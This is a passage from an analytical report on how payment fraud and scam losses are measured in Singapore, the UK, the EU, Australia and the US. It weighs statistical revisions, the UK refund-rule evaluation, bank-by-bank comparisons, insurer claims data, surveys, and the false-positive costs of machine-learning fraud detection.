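Some of these rises and falls change in size when statisticians revise their figures. In August 2025, ScamShield's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*, a Singapore government summary, reported losses of S$456.4 million for the first half of that year, 12.6% less than a year before. A year later the police put losses for the same six months at S$500.2 million, which reduces the fall to 4.3%. The revision barely changed the number of cases, from 19,665 to 19,644, so the difference came almost entirely from the amounts recorded as lost.

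An earlier revision was even larger. The police first said that victims lost S$385.6 million in the first half of 2024. They later raised this by 35%, to S$522.4 million, because they had reclassified cases, according to The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$456mil in first half of 2025* (2025).

These revisions affect the 17.9% fall reported for the first half of 2026, which compares a first estimate, S$410.6 million, with a figure that the police had already had a year to correct. If the 2026 figure rises as much as the 2025 one did, it will reach about S$450 million, a fall of 10%. If it rises as much as the 2024 one did, it will reach about S$556 million, an increase of 11%. The first outcome seems more likely, but in either case it is fairer to compare the two first estimates, which also gives a fall of 10%.

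The revised half-year figure also affects the apparent timing of the improvement. Subtracting the revised S$500.2 million for January to June from the 2025 total leaves about S$413 million for July to December, almost the same as in the following six months. These figures suggest that losses fell sharply in the middle of 2025 and then levelled off. But the police published the annual total six months before the revised half-year figure. If they later raise the annual total too, estimated losses for the second half of 2025 will be higher and the improvement in 2026 larger.

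Revisions can also make a trend look worse. Take Five first reported British losses of £629.3 million for the first half of 2025. A year later, Business Quarter reported an 8% rise to £659.5 million, which implies a base of about £611 million, so UK Finance seems to have lowered the earlier figure. Compared with the original figure, the rise would have been about 5%.

Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre undercounted bank reports that involved a loss in its report for 2024, giving 136,719 instead of 163,860. The data had more rows than the spreadsheet could handle, and neither the centre nor the exchange that supplied the data noticed. Using the corrected figure, loss reports from banks rose by 22% in 2025, rather than the 46% implied by the original one.

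Different fraud series for the same country can also show different trends without any error. Cifas, a British fraud-prevention organisation, runs a national database of fraud cases. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Cifas received over 220,000 cases in the first half of 2026, the most for any first half, and that account takeovers and identity fraud drove the increase. In the same months, UK Finance's count of unauthorised fraud fell by 17%. UK Finance counts only cards and accounts that lost money, so it leaves out account takeovers in which the criminal gets nothing. A bank that catches more account takeovers before any money leaves could therefore help raise the Cifas count and lower UK Finance's.

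### How much one technology can move a total

The effect of one bank's new model is hard to detect in national totals. Ant International's best model cut its losses by about 38% compared with the system it replaced. If a British bank with 15% of the country's card losses achieved the same reduction, national card losses would fall by 5.7%, or about £34 million. Between 2016 and 2025, those losses rose or fell by 6% or more in seven years out of nine, so the bank's improvement would be hard to distinguish from normal yearly variation.

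If every bank made that gain at once, losses would fall by more than a third. The British card series shows no such drop, so the industry cannot have made a sudden gain of that size unless criminals offset it. A gradual gain is still possible. Banks have also replaced their models at different times, so there is no single year in which to look for a sudden drop.

Comparing countries gives only limited evidence of whether machine learning reduces losses. In 2025, scam losses fell by 18% in Singapore but rose by 8% in Australia and 19% in the UK, and reported fraud losses in the United States rose by about 30%. Large banks in all four countries use machine learning to score payments. The technology alone therefore does not determine whether losses rise or fall, but it may have kept them lower in all four countries than they would otherwise have been. National totals cannot refute a vendor's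 claim that losses would have been worse without its product.

Other changes within a country can affect fraud losses as much as a model does. A British police unit funded by the banking industry estimated that it saved £273 million in 2025, up from £64.9 million in 2024. That £208 million rise is larger than the £148 million a year that better card fraud prevention might be worth. The police estimate probably has the same weaknesses as the banks' own prevention figures, and some of the money may appear in both.

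Fraud totals are more useful when they separate fraud that a measure could affect from fraud that it could not. Chips make a card hard to copy but don't protect a card number typed into a website. Between 2016 and 2025, counterfeit losses in Britain fell by 87% while losses on remote purchases fell by only 2%, which is much better evidence that chips work than the overall total is. Confirmation of Payee should reduce redirection scams but not most fraudulent-payee scams. Losses have followed that pattern, although some criminals may have switched from one to the other. No comparable split exists for machine learning, because banks use it on nearly every type of payment.

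## Evaluations that compare banks, rules and payment types

National totals cannot separate the effect of one technology from everything else that changed in the same year. A comparison group can give a better estimate, even if it wasn't randomly assigned. Suppose a bank installs a new model, and its scam losses fall from £100 to £70 for every £1 million its customers send. Over the same period, losses at similar banks without the model fall from £100 to £85. This suggests that £15 of the first bank's fall would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the model is the other £15. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate.

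The estimate is right only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the model. Banks often buy a new system after an unusually bad year, and losses tend to fall after such a year even without a new system (regression to the mean). Spillover can also bias this comparison, as it can a randomised test, because if the model drives criminals to the other banks, fraud that has only moved looks like fraud that was prevented.

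### The UK's refund requirement

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund scam victims. The rule changed banks' incentives, and they responded partly by improving their detection. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned from Frontier Economics, covers the rule's first year and an earlier policy of publishing how much each large bank's customers lose to scams and how much they get back. The consultancy used 25 interviews, a survey, and monthly data that 23 payment firms had to supply. Those firms handle about 95% of payments through Faster Payments, the UK's main system for instant transfers.

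Frontier Economics compared April to December 2023, before the regulator had finalised the rule, with the year from October 2024. It dated each scam by when the victim paid, and counted only scams reported within six months so that recent and earlier months were comparable. After adjusting for the usual summer peak, it found that scam losses were 21% lower, a fall of £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million sent fell from £181 to £116. If losses from scams reported later fell by the same proportion, the total reduction was £91 million.

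This is a before-and-after difference, because the rule applied to every firm on the same day, leaving no comparison group. Frontier Economics acknowledges that it could not control for other causes. It believes scams would have grown without the rule, partly because criminals now have AI tools. If so, £73 million is an underestimate. But other measures took effect at the same time. In October 2024 more firms had to check payees' names, and at the end of that month a new law let banks hold suspicious payments for longer.

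The evaluation found that the five firms that had received the most scam money per pound cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. Outgoing scams followed a similar pattern. Frontier Economics takes this as a sign that the rule worked, since the worst performers had the most to lose from it.

Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, and a milder version appeared before the rule. The PSR's *Metric A* results page gives rates for both 2022 and 2023 for 18 firms that received scam payments. The five with the highest rates in 2022 cut them by 24% to 67%, while changes among the five with the lowest ranged from a 20% fall to an 11% rise. Some firms may already have been preparing for the rule, since the regulator published its refund policy in June 2023. The falls after the rule were steeper, at 52% to 94%, so it probably had some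 effect, but it can't explain all of the reduction.

UK Finance's figures show scam losses rising by 19% in 2025, which Frontier Economics attributes to delays in recording scams. Victims may take 18 months on average to report an investment scam, so many of the cases closed in 2025 began before the rule. The two sources broadly agree once investment scams are excluded and the data are put on a similar basis. This explanation is plausible, but it means the evaluation shows almost nothing about investment scams, the largest source of unrefunded losses. The explanation also becomes weaker the longer losses keep rising, and they were still rising in the first half of 2026.

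Some of the fraud may have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Scam payments abroad from personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after being fairly stable before that. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but that growth began well before the rule, and most firms' data already included these payments.

| Estimated effect per year | Amount |
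|---|---|
| Fall in scams that victims reported within six months | £73m |
| Extra costs for payment firms | £44m to £56m |
| Net benefit on these two items | £17m to £29m |
| Fall in scams not yet reported, if they followed the same trend | £18m |
| Rise in scam payments abroad, if the rule caused all of it | £39m |
| Net benefit with all items | −£4m to £8m |

Frontier Economics still thinks the true net benefit is positive, because scams would probably have grown without the rule. It did not put a value on delays and extra checks for honest customers, which the regulator had earlier estimated would cost £6 million to £25 million a year. Including that cost would make the last row of the table almost entirely negative. The evaluation found more friction on risky payments, such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges, but no clear sign that people used Faster Payments less.

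Customers gained more than these net figures, because refunds move losses from victims to banks. The share of scam losses that banks refunded rose from 54% to 65%, which was worth £39 million a year to victims. The fall in scams saved them another £34 million that banks would not have refunded under the old arrangements. Refunds therefore made up a little over half of the consumer gain.

### Tools and the reason to use them

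Twenty of the 23 firms told Frontier Economics that they had increased their monitoring and profiling of outgoing payments since April 2023, and several had expanded their use of machine learning. About 15 firms changed their warnings, about 12 spoke to customers more often about suspicious payments, and eight began holding high-risk payments while they investigated.

Firms that had not been refunding victims changed the most. Before the rule, many large banks followed a voluntary refund code. In 2023, its members returned 68% of scam losses, compared with 17% at most firms outside it. One firm outside the code had expected the new rule to cost it £15 million to £20 million a year. After a review led by its chief executive, it introduced new machine-learning models, payment holds, checks on incoming money and clearer warnings. The firm called its potential losses "the main driver behind the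 investment". Its losses were about half its forecast, even though it was handling many more payments.

By contrast, a bank that already refunded victims was running "33 AI driven models" to detect fraud. Another bank had planned its new detection model for outgoing payments before the rule, and the rule did not change that plan. The rule did strengthen the bank's case for spending on incoming payments, because receiving banks now pay half of each refund.

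These accounts suggest that the technology did not hold firms back. Machine learning was available to all of them, and the firms that already covered scam losses had generally bought it. The others invested when they had to cover those losses too. The published rankings, which put banks' reputations at risk but not their money, had little effect. Most firms used them to compare themselves with rivals, and Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that customers left the banks that ranked poorly.

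Firms introduced the models together with warnings, holds and extra staff, so the evaluation cannot show what the models contributed. Frontier Economics estimates that the rule led firms to spend an extra £31 million to £42 million a year on detecting and preventing fraud. If that spending caused the whole £73 million fall in scams, it prevented roughly £2 of scams for each £1 spent, but only part of the money went on models.

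### Banks that bought the same tool

The regulator's figures allow a rough test of a single product, Mastercard's Consumer Fraud Risk, which TSB began using in early 2023. Mastercard based its claim of nearly £100 million in possible savings on TSB's first four months with the tool. When it announced the tool, Mastercard also named Lloyds, Halifax, Bank of Scotland, NatWest and Monzo among nine British banks that had signed up. The table shows how much customers of the 14 largest banking groups lost to scams for each £1 million they sent. The last column of losses comes from the PSR's *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026).

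| Banking group | 2022 | 2023 | 1 Jan to 7 Oct 2024 | Change, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Named users of the tool** | | | | |
| TSB | £348 | £266 | £278 | −20% |
| Monzo | £280 | £213 | £201 | −28% |
| Lloyds, Halifax, Bank of Scotland | £274 | £228 | £218 | −20% |
| NatWest, RBS, Ulster Bank | £134 | £92 | £86 | −36% |
| **Other groups** | | | | |
| Santander | £322 | £162 | £181 | −44% |
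| Metro Bank | £280 | £266 | £377 | +35% |
| HSBC, First Direct | £234 | £159 | £178 | −24% |
| Nationwide | £207 | £219 | £207 | 0% |
| Co-operative Bank | £196 | £125 | £169 | −14% |
| Clydesdale, Virgin Money | £156 | £160 | £112 | −28% |
| Barclays | £144 | £135 | £149 | +3% |
| Starling | £112 | £105 | £168 | +50% |
| Danske Bank | £57 | £44 | £105 | +84% |
| AIB | £23 | £38 | £14 | −39% |

TSB's record alone gives little support to the claim. In 2022 its customers had the highest loss rate of the 14 groups, as the PSR reported at the time. The rate fell by 24% in 2023, but five other groups had larger falls, and it rose slightly in 2024. Over the whole period TSB's rate fell by 20%, the same as the median fall for the other 13 groups. Scam money arriving in TSB accounts fell from £605 per £1 million received in 2022 to £408 in 2023. It then rose to £541 in 2024, the highest rate among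 the large banks, according to the consumer group Which?.

Rates fell by at least 20% in all four named groups, with a median fall of 24%, compared with 7% for the other ten. But eight of the 14 groups improved by at least 20%, so there is about a 7% chance that four groups picked at random would all have done so. Three of the four also started with some of the highest rates, which makes regression to the mean likely. Santander started with the second-highest rate and improved more than any of the four.

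Some of the other ten groups were probably using the tool too, since Mastercard did not name every customer and 11 banks had used it by mid-2024. That would hide part of any real benefit. The PSR does not compare individual banks across these years, because its 2024 data stop when the refund rule began. The figures are consistent with either a useful tool or one that made no difference.

### Payments with and without a second check

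Since 2020, EU law has required two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint, for many electronic payments. The EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* compares fraud on payments that went through this check, called strong customer authentication (SCA), with fraud on payments that did not.

In 2024, the fraud rate on card payments within the European Economic Area (EEA) was twice as high without strong customer authentication as with it. When the merchant's payment firm was outside the EEA, the rate without this check was three times as high by value. The card fraud rate was also about 17 times higher on payments through firms outside the EEA, where the check may not be compulsory, than on domestic payments. The EBA and ECB see these gaps as evidence that the rule requiring the check works.

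The comparison within the EEA probably understates the check's effect in some cases and overstates it in others, because the two groups contain different payments. Payments without the check include billions of small contactless purchases in shops, where fraud is rare, and online purchases that fall outside the rule, where fraud is common. The 17-fold gap is even harder to interpret, because fraud outside the EEA was much higher even on payments that went through the check, so the regions differ in something besides the check. Criminals with stolen European card details also have a reason to use them at shops outside the EEA that don't ask for a second proof of identity. If the rule sends them there, it widens the gap without reducing fraud by the same amount.

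Bank transfers show how misleading such a comparison can be. Transfers that went through the check had a higher fraud rate than those that didn't, because firms skip the check mostly for transfers between a customer's own accounts and for payments through secure corporate systems, which criminals rarely target. Many fraudulent transfers also pass the check because the victim completes it. Criminals persuaded the payer to send the money in 74% of transfer fraud by value in 2024, up from 65% a year earlier. The EBA concludes that these newer types of fraud will need other defences.

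Another limitation is that full figures start in 2022, two years after the rule took effect, so they cannot show how far fraud fell when banks introduced the check.

### Payments that a model scored as safe

Data on one exemption from SCA come close to an official record of risk scoring in use. A payment firm may skip the check on an online payment of up to €500 if its own risk analysis rates the payment as low-risk. To use the exemption, the firm must keep its fraud rate on card payments below 0.13% for payments up to €100, and below 0.01% for payments up to €500. The firm bears the loss if an exempted payment turns out to be fraudulent. In 2024 this exemption covered about 29% of online card payments that skipped the check, more than any other exemption.

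| Why an online card payment skipped the check | Fraud rate, first half of 2022 | Fraud rate, second half of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis rated it low-risk | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Small amount | 0.12% | 0.11% |
| Payee on the customer's trusted list | 0.10% | 0.02% |
| Recurring payment | 0.08% | 0.13% |
| Merchant started the payment under an earlier agreement | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Other reasons, including payments outside the rule | 0.14% | 0.16% |

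The average fraud rate for all online card payments in 2024 was 0.091%, so the payments that firms had picked out as unusually safe had about as much fraud as online card payments overall. That looks poor for the models, because the selection should have pushed the rate well below average. The result was worse for electronic money, which includes prepaid balances held in apps. Payments exempted by risk analysis had a fraud rate of 0.142%, compared with 0.018% for all electronic money payments, although the overall figure includes in-person payments.

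The models kept fraud on these payments close to the average even without the second check, and at about half the rate of payments that skipped it for other reasons. But those other payments include purchases from merchants outside the EEA, which were riskier to begin with. To measure how much protection it gives up by relying on the score, a firm could send a random sample of the payments it scored as safe through the check anyway and compare their fraud rate with that of the rest.

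Between early 2022 and late 2024, the fraud rate on payments exempted by risk analysis fell by between a tenth and three-tenths, allowing for rounding, while the overall card fraud rate rose from 0.026% to 0.031%. The exemption's share of unchecked online card payments grew from 26% to 31%, so the fall did not come from exempting fewer payments. The fall is consistent with better scoring, although firms may also have moved the exemption towards safer shops or smaller purchases.

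### Chips, name checks and the room left for detection

Other defences have also reduced fraud, and some probably did more than any model. The chip card is the clearest example. In the EEA in 2024, the fraud rate on in-person card payments was 0.007%, a thirteenth of the online rate. Card issuers use models to score both kinds of payment, so scoring is unlikely to explain most of that gap. A criminal in a shop needs the physical card, and the chip makes it hard to copy. This also fits the steep fall in British counterfeit losses.

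The effect of payee-name checks is harder to judge. Confirmation of Payee, the British version, started at the largest banking groups in 2020 and covered about 90% of transfers. The regulator extended it to more firms in October 2023 and October 2024, raising coverage of Faster Payments to about 99%. Frontier Economics argues that most of the benefit must have come before 2023, so the checks cannot explain much of the 21% fall in scams.

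The timing does not fit that account neatly. Losses to redirection scams, which name checks can catch, rose from £220 million in 2020 to £284 million in 2021, after the big banks had introduced the checks. They fell by half only later. One possible reason is that criminals could still use accounts at firms without name checks. In 2024, firms outside the 14 largest groups received 34% of scam money but only 19% of consumers' Faster Payments by value. If criminals were using such gaps, extending name checks to the last tenth could have mattered more than its size suggests.

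Name checks rarely stop scams in which the payee is a criminal, but using these scams as a comparison group can overstate the savings if criminals switch to them from redirection scams. Losses to criminal payees grew from £299 million in 2021 to £437 million in 2025. If losses to redirection scams had grown at the same rate, they would have reached about £415 million instead of £139 million, an apparent saving of £276 million. But suppose that £100 million of the 2025 losses to criminal payees, less than a quarter, came from criminals who had switched from redirection scams. Without that £100 million, losses to criminal payees would have been £337 million, and the same method would predict £320 million of losses to redirection scams. The saving on redirection scams would then be £181 million, and subtracting the £100 million that criminals stole another way leaves £81 million, 70% less than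 the first estimate.

Machine learning has the most room to contribute where these other defences do little, and the best example is identifying accounts that receive scam money. The receiving bank cannot warn the victim, so it has to recognise the account from how its owner opened it and how money moves through it. Firms most often told Frontier Economics that they had changed their handling of incoming payments by adding monitoring and profiling systems, either their own or bought from specialists. The worst-performing firms cut their scam rates on these payments by 52% to 94%.

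Even there, other explanations remain. Some firms refused more applicants for new accounts, the victims' own banks may have blocked more payments to firms with a bad record, and rates at the worst firms were already falling. The regulator's evaluators have monthly scam figures from each firm. If they also knew when each firm started scoring incoming payments, they could compare firms that started early with those that started late, as Mastercard could for its own tool.

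## Insurance claims and surveys

Most of the loss figures so far come from banks, payment firms, police and complaints. Insurers keep a separate record. When a company claims for a fraud loss, the insurer checks what happened before it pays. Because it pays from its own funds, it has a financial reason to reject false or inflated claims. Paid claims are therefore among the best-verified records of fraud losses.

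The insurers that publish most about stolen payments sell cyber insurance, and nearly all their policyholders are businesses, so their claims are only indirect evidence about households. Many also sell security products, and alarming averages help sell both. An insurer may therefore summarise its claims in the most striking way, though it gains nothing by exaggerating any single claim.

### Thefts from insured companies

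Financial fraud is the most common type of claim at At-Bay, a US cyber insurer. Typically, a criminal emails a company a false invoice or new bank details for a real supplier, and the staff send the money. According to At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), financial fraud made up about 30% of claims in 2025, and the average theft rose 16% to $285,000.

Claims for financial fraud were 58% more frequent in 2025 than in 2021. More than two-thirds of the rise came in 2022, and the rate has barely changed since 2023. At-Bay attributes the growth to generative AI, which helps criminals write convincing emails, but ChatGPT was not released until the end of 2022.

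The rise in the average theft is also doubtful, because At-Bay gave higher averages for earlier years in its *2024 InsurSec Rankings* (2024) and *6 Key Findings from the 2025 InsurSec Rankings Report*.

| Year | Claim frequency (2021 = 100) | Average theft, 2026 report | Average theft, earlier reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 140 | not given | not given |
| 2023 | 155 | $199,000 | $219,000 |
| 2024 | 156 | $245,000 | $286,000 |
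| 2025 | 158 | $285,000 | none yet |

The earlier figure for 2024 covers fraudulent wire transfers, which may be a narrower group. If the groups are the same, At-Bay first published the same average for both years, and the 2025 figure may also be revised down.

A single large theft can also raise the average. At-Bay recovered $56 million for its customers in 2025 and reports a 42% recovery rate. If that rate is the share of stolen money recovered, customers lost about $133 million in roughly 470 thefts. The largest theft, $9.65 million, would have added about $20,000 to the average, half of the increase since 2024, although the 2024 average also included a $5.2 million theft.

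Among victims in 2024 and 2025, 70% of those who told At-Bay within three days got some money back, compared with 28% of those who waited 15 to 30 days.

Coalition, a cyber insurer with more than 100,000 policyholders, recovered $21.8 million in 2025, according to its *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026). It recovered $31 million in 2024, when the average initial loss was $185,000 (Claims Journal, 2025). Coalition's average cost for all types of cyber claim fell 19% in 2025, while that of At-Bay, a rival insurer, rose 2% to a record $221,000. The trends probably differ because the two insure different companies.

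In 20% of Coalition's transfer-fraud cases, criminals sent instructions directly to the bank without deceiving any employee. The bank is best placed to stop these payments. The insurers presumably know which bank sent each payment, but neither report gives loss rates by bank, which would help show which banks' detection works.

### Customers with and without email filters

No cyber insurer appears to have compared customers whose banks use machine learning with customers whose banks don't. The nearest comparison concerns email filters, which automatically block suspicious messages before anyone pays. In 2024 At-Bay published email-related claim rates for customers with an added filter and for customers who relied on their email provider alone.

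| Customer's email set-up | Rate of email claims |
|---|---|
| Any provider, with an added filter | 0.116% |
| Google Workspace alone | 0.053% |
| Microsoft 365 alone | 0.168% |
| Microsoft Exchange alone | 0.180% |

Customers with a filter had 31% fewer claims than those using Microsoft 365 alone, but more than twice as many as those using Google Workspace alone. At-Bay does not divide the filter users by provider, so the table cannot show what a filter adds to either one. Companies with revenue above $100 million also had about three times as many email claims as those below $25 million, so if large companies buy more filters, the comparison understates the benefit of filters. The claims also include ransomware and data breaches, although financial fraud accounted for 61% of them in 2023.

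At-Bay also ranked individual filters. Sophos came last in 2024, with a claim rate of 0.189%, but ranked in the top three a year later. At-Bay had warned that few of its customers used Sophos. At that rate, a thousand customers would make about two claims, so one claim more or fewer could change the ranking.

In the later analysis, email claims rose 53% in 2024 among customers with filters, rose 65% among Microsoft 365 customers and tripled among Google customers. At-Bay says email claims rose 30% overall, less than in any of these groups. This could happen if many customers moved into safer groups or belonged to none of the groups, but At-Bay does not explain the difference.

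At-Bay concludes that older filters miss well-written fraudulent emails that contain no malicious links, and it recommends newer AI-based tools, including its own Stance Fraud Defense, launched in 2025. At-Bay says the tool protected 40% of enrolled accounts against an active attack. Like the card networks' figures for prevented fraud, this measures blocked attacks rather than customer losses. At-Bay could compare actual losses, because it holds claims records for customers with and without the tool.

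### Insurers' own search for false claims

Insurers are also victims of fraud, and many use machine learning to flag suspicious claims, such as an invented car crash or an inflated repair bill. British insurers detected £1.34 billion of fraudulent claims in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to Association of British Insurers figures in Actuarial Post's *Insurers detect £1.34 billion of bogus claims*. The number of cases fell 2.7% to 93,900, so the increase came from larger claims.

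The total value of detected fraud can rise without any improvement in detection. Insurers found 51,700 false motor claims worth £576 million in 2024, according to ABI's *Fraudulent insurance claims continue to top 1 billion*, and 51,900 worth £625 million in 2025. The number of claims barely changed, but their average value rose by about 8%. More expensive parts and repairs could explain this without any change in detection or in the amount of fraud.

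Individual insurers also report record amounts of detected fraud. *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims* (Simms, 2026) reports that Zurich detected 4,359 fraudulent claims in the past 12 months, averaging about £25,000 each. Insurance Business' *Aviva detects record £233 million in fraud* attributes much of the increase at Aviva to customers exaggerating real losses. *Allianz turns to AI to tackle huge spike in insurance fraud* (Garlick, 2025) reports that detected fraud at Allianz UK rose 34% to £92.6 million in the first half of 2025.

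None of these figures includes an estimate of the false claims that insurers paid, so a record total may mean only that there was more fraud to catch, as with prevented payment fraud. Unlike the Medicare savings that the US inspector general audited, the ABI's total has not been independently certified.

Consumers would benefit through lower premiums. The ABI and the police both say that fraud raises costs for honest customers, but neither estimates how much detection has lowered those costs. No British insurer appears to have published its losses or premiums before and after it introduced machine learning. Such a comparison would also need to adjust for repair costs, the weather and court awards, which all affect premiums.

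### Losses that victims never report

The FTC estimates that fraud cost Americans as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. It reached that figure by adjusting the $12.5 billion in reported losses for victims who never file a complaint.

The adjustment is a division. Surveys of the public ask people whether they have lost money to fraud and whether they complained to anyone, which gives a rough reporting rate. Dividing reported losses by that rate gives an estimate of all losses:

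estimated loss = reported loss ÷ share of losses reported

The FTC's upper figure implies that people report about 6.4% of the money they lose. If that share rose to 7%, reported losses would grow by about 9% with no additional fraud.

The reporting rate for very large losses matters most. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $3 billion in 2025, and 6,769 people who each lost at least $100,000 accounted for 70% of that, or about $2.1 billion, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026). The FTC estimates that this age group actually lost between $13.5 billion and $119.5 billion, according to Novak's *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (2026). The FTC says that under-reporting, "particularly when losses are high, is not well understood".

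If only one in 16 such victims reported the loss, about 108,000 people lost a total of $34 billion. If half reported it, about 13,500 people lost $4.2 billion. A survey could not easily show which estimate is closer to the truth, because a sample of 1,000 older Americans would be expected to include one or two such victims in the first case and probably none in the second.

The adjustment also affects the trend. Older people's reported losses rose 25% in 2025, while the FTC's upper estimate of their losses rose 47%. The estimate starts from the same reports, so the two figures don't independently confirm each other.

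Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) estimates that scams cost Americans of all ages at least $119 billion a year. The advocacy group applied under-reporting patterns from the Bureau of Justice Statistics to complaints made to the FBI in 2024. Its total matches the FTC's upper estimate for older people in 2025 only by coincidence. Both calculations support the view that most losses go unreported, but neither is precise enough to show the effect of better fraud detection.

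### What victims say about refunds

For its *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025), the UK's Payment Systems Regulator paid the research firm Thinks Insight & Strategy to survey scam victims in August 2025, ten months after refunds became compulsory. Of 1,012 adults in an online panel chosen to represent the public, only 73 said they had sent money to a scammer since November 2024, so the researchers recruited more victims to reach a total of 506.

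Among these victims, 39% got all their money back and another 39% got nothing. In the previous year's survey, 46% got nothing, but that survey covered scams over five years. The new results still look much worse than the regulator's finding that banks refunded 89% of losses covered by the rules.

The two figures measure different things. The survey counts people, so a £30 loss counts the same as a £30,000 one. A third of the victims lost less than £50, and banks may deduct up to £100 from a refund. A quarter had told nobody about the scam, and 71% had not heard of the refund rule. Some may also have paid by card, which the rule doesn't cover. Among those who told their bank, 71% got at least some money back.

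The published results do not show whether the bank warned the victim before the payment, so they cannot be used to distinguish scams the bank missed from scams it flagged but the victim paid anyway. Alipay's researchers asked about warnings, but they interviewed only 17 victims.

Only 86 people in the UK survey had lost more than £1,000. Of those, 47% said the fraud had left them financially worse off, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. An estimate of total losses would be far less reliable. Each person in the original sample represented about 53,000 British adults, so a single £200,000 loss would have added more than £10 billion to a national estimate, over 18 times the scam losses that UK banks recorded in 2025. If the survey had missed that person's loss, the estimate might have looked reassuringly low. The regulator sensibly didn't use the survey to estimate total losses.

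### What banks say about their tools

Surveys of banks have the opposite problem, since respondents know their losses but not what they would have lost without their tools. PYMNTS Intelligence, the research arm of a payments trade publication, ran several in 2026. PYMNTS's *42% of Issuers Say AI Has Cut Fraud Losses* (2026) takes its headline from one of them, and the 42% are card issuers that reported saving at least $5 million each. An issuer that would otherwise lose $500 million a year could reach that threshold by cutting losses 1%, while one that would otherwise lose $4 million could not reach it. The savings are also the issuers' own estimates, made without a control group.

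PYMNTS's *Banks Narrow Fraud Technology Divide but Deliver Uneven Results* (October 2026) reported that every institution surveyed used behavioural analytics, which looks for unusual customer behaviour, and that 96% used AI. Regional banks, community banks and credit unions had nearly caught up with large banks in the tools they used. Even so, large banks and financial technology firms reported sharply different changes in fraud losses. The article's highlights don't identify a sponsor or give the number of institutions surveyed, so the size of these differences deserves little weight.

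This survey is a poor test of whether AI works because almost everyone in it uses AI, leaving few non-users to compare them with. Like the comparison between countries, it does suggest that having the technology does not determine the results.

Spending on fraud prevention is also a poor guide to whether it works. PYMNTS's *Fraud Becomes a Bigger Cost of Running a Neobank* (2026) reports that digital-only banks are spending far more on prevention while their fraud losses keep rising. Their tools may be failing, or the banks may be spending more because criminals are attacking them more often. Many of these banks are also growing quickly, and a bank with twice as many customers can lose more in total even if each customer is safer. Surveying banks on their losses per $1,000 of payments, before and after each new tool, would at least remove the effect of growth.

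## The cost to honest customers

A bank could cut its fraud losses almost to zero by refusing most payments, so lower losses are good for consumers only if the bank achieves them without obstructing too many honest customers. A false positive is an honest payment or customer that a system flags as fraudulent. It becomes a false decline if the firm refuses the payment.

### How many honest payments a system stops

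In the scoring stage of Ant International's trial, the 0.5% of payments that the newer model ranked highest included 29.79% of frauds, compared with 7.39% for the older model. Converting those shares into numbers of customers requires the fraud rate, which Ant's researchers do not give. The table assumes that 500 of every million payments are fraudulent and that each model stops the 5,000 payments it ranks highest.

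| Per million payments | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 37 | 149 |
| Honest payments stopped | 4,963 | 4,851 |
| Honest payments stopped per fraud caught | 134 | 33 |

The newer model catches four times as many frauds but stops only 112 fewer honest payments, a reduction of about 2%. Even a perfect model would stop 4,500 honest payments if it used the whole budget, because there are only 500 frauds to find. Honest customers gain much from a better model only if the firm also intervenes less often. Han and colleagues held the budget constant, so Ant used the better model to catch more fraud rather than to interrupt fewer people.

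Some published results imply far fewer false positives. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) reports a precision of 85.73%, or about one false positive for every six frauds caught. However, 3.4% of its test payments were fraudulent. If only 0.05% were, and the model still caught the same share of frauds and wrongly flagged the same share of honest payments, it would flag about 12 honest payments for each fraud caught, and its precision would fall to about 8%.

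### When a payment is worth stopping

Whether 33 honest payments per fraud is too many depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *L* the loss if it is, *s* the share of that loss that stopping the payment saves, and *c* the cost to an honest customer of being stopped. Stopping the payment pays when the expected saving exceeds the expected cost:

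*p* × *s* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

Solving for *p* gives the lowest probability at which the bank should act:

*p* > *c* ÷ (*c* + *s* × *L*)

The examples below assume that *c* is £5 and *s* is 0.8, since nobody has measured either reliably. The losses are the 2025 averages from UK Finance (2026).

| Type of fraud | Average loss | Stop the payment if *p* is above | Honest payments worth stopping per fraud |
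|---|---|---|---|
| Remote card purchase | £132 | 4.5% | 21 |
| APP scam | about £2,320 | 0.3% | 371 |

On these assumptions, a bank looking for scams can justify almost 18 times as many false alarms as one looking for stolen cards.

Researchers tested one version of their model on Ant's digital-wallet payments at three budgets, showing the practical effect of the thresholds. The table again assumes 500 frauds per million.

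| Payments, ranked by risk score | Frauds among them | Share fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Highest 1,000 | 56 | 5.6% |
| Next 4,000 | 86 | 2.1% |
| Next 5,000 | 39 | 0.8% |

If all the frauds were average card purchases, only the highest 1,000 payments would be worth stopping, whereas all 10,000 would be if they were average scams. A firm that uses one budget for every kind of fraud is therefore likely to stop too many small purchases and too few large transfers.

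The threshold for card purchases has also risen. According to UK Finance, the average remote-purchase fraud was £300 in 2015, which would put the threshold at 2%. Stopping criminals is harder to justify when they take less from each card, even if they steal as much in total.

Many scams are much smaller than the average. A third of the victims in the Payment Systems Regulator's survey lost less than £50, and the threshold for a £50 loss is 11%. But the amount of one payment can understate the potential loss. The average romance scam involves nearly ten payments of about £640, so a bank that convinces the victim at the first one might save them over £6,000. The savings also depend on how often the bank's intervention works. If a warning stops only a quarter of scam payments, *s* is 0.25 and the threshold for an average scam rises to 0.9%. Alipay's new warnings stopped roughly 40 to 50 safe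 payments for each fraud case prevented. If each stopped safe payment costs £5, that is £200 to £250 per case, which is worthwhile if the typical scam loss is larger.

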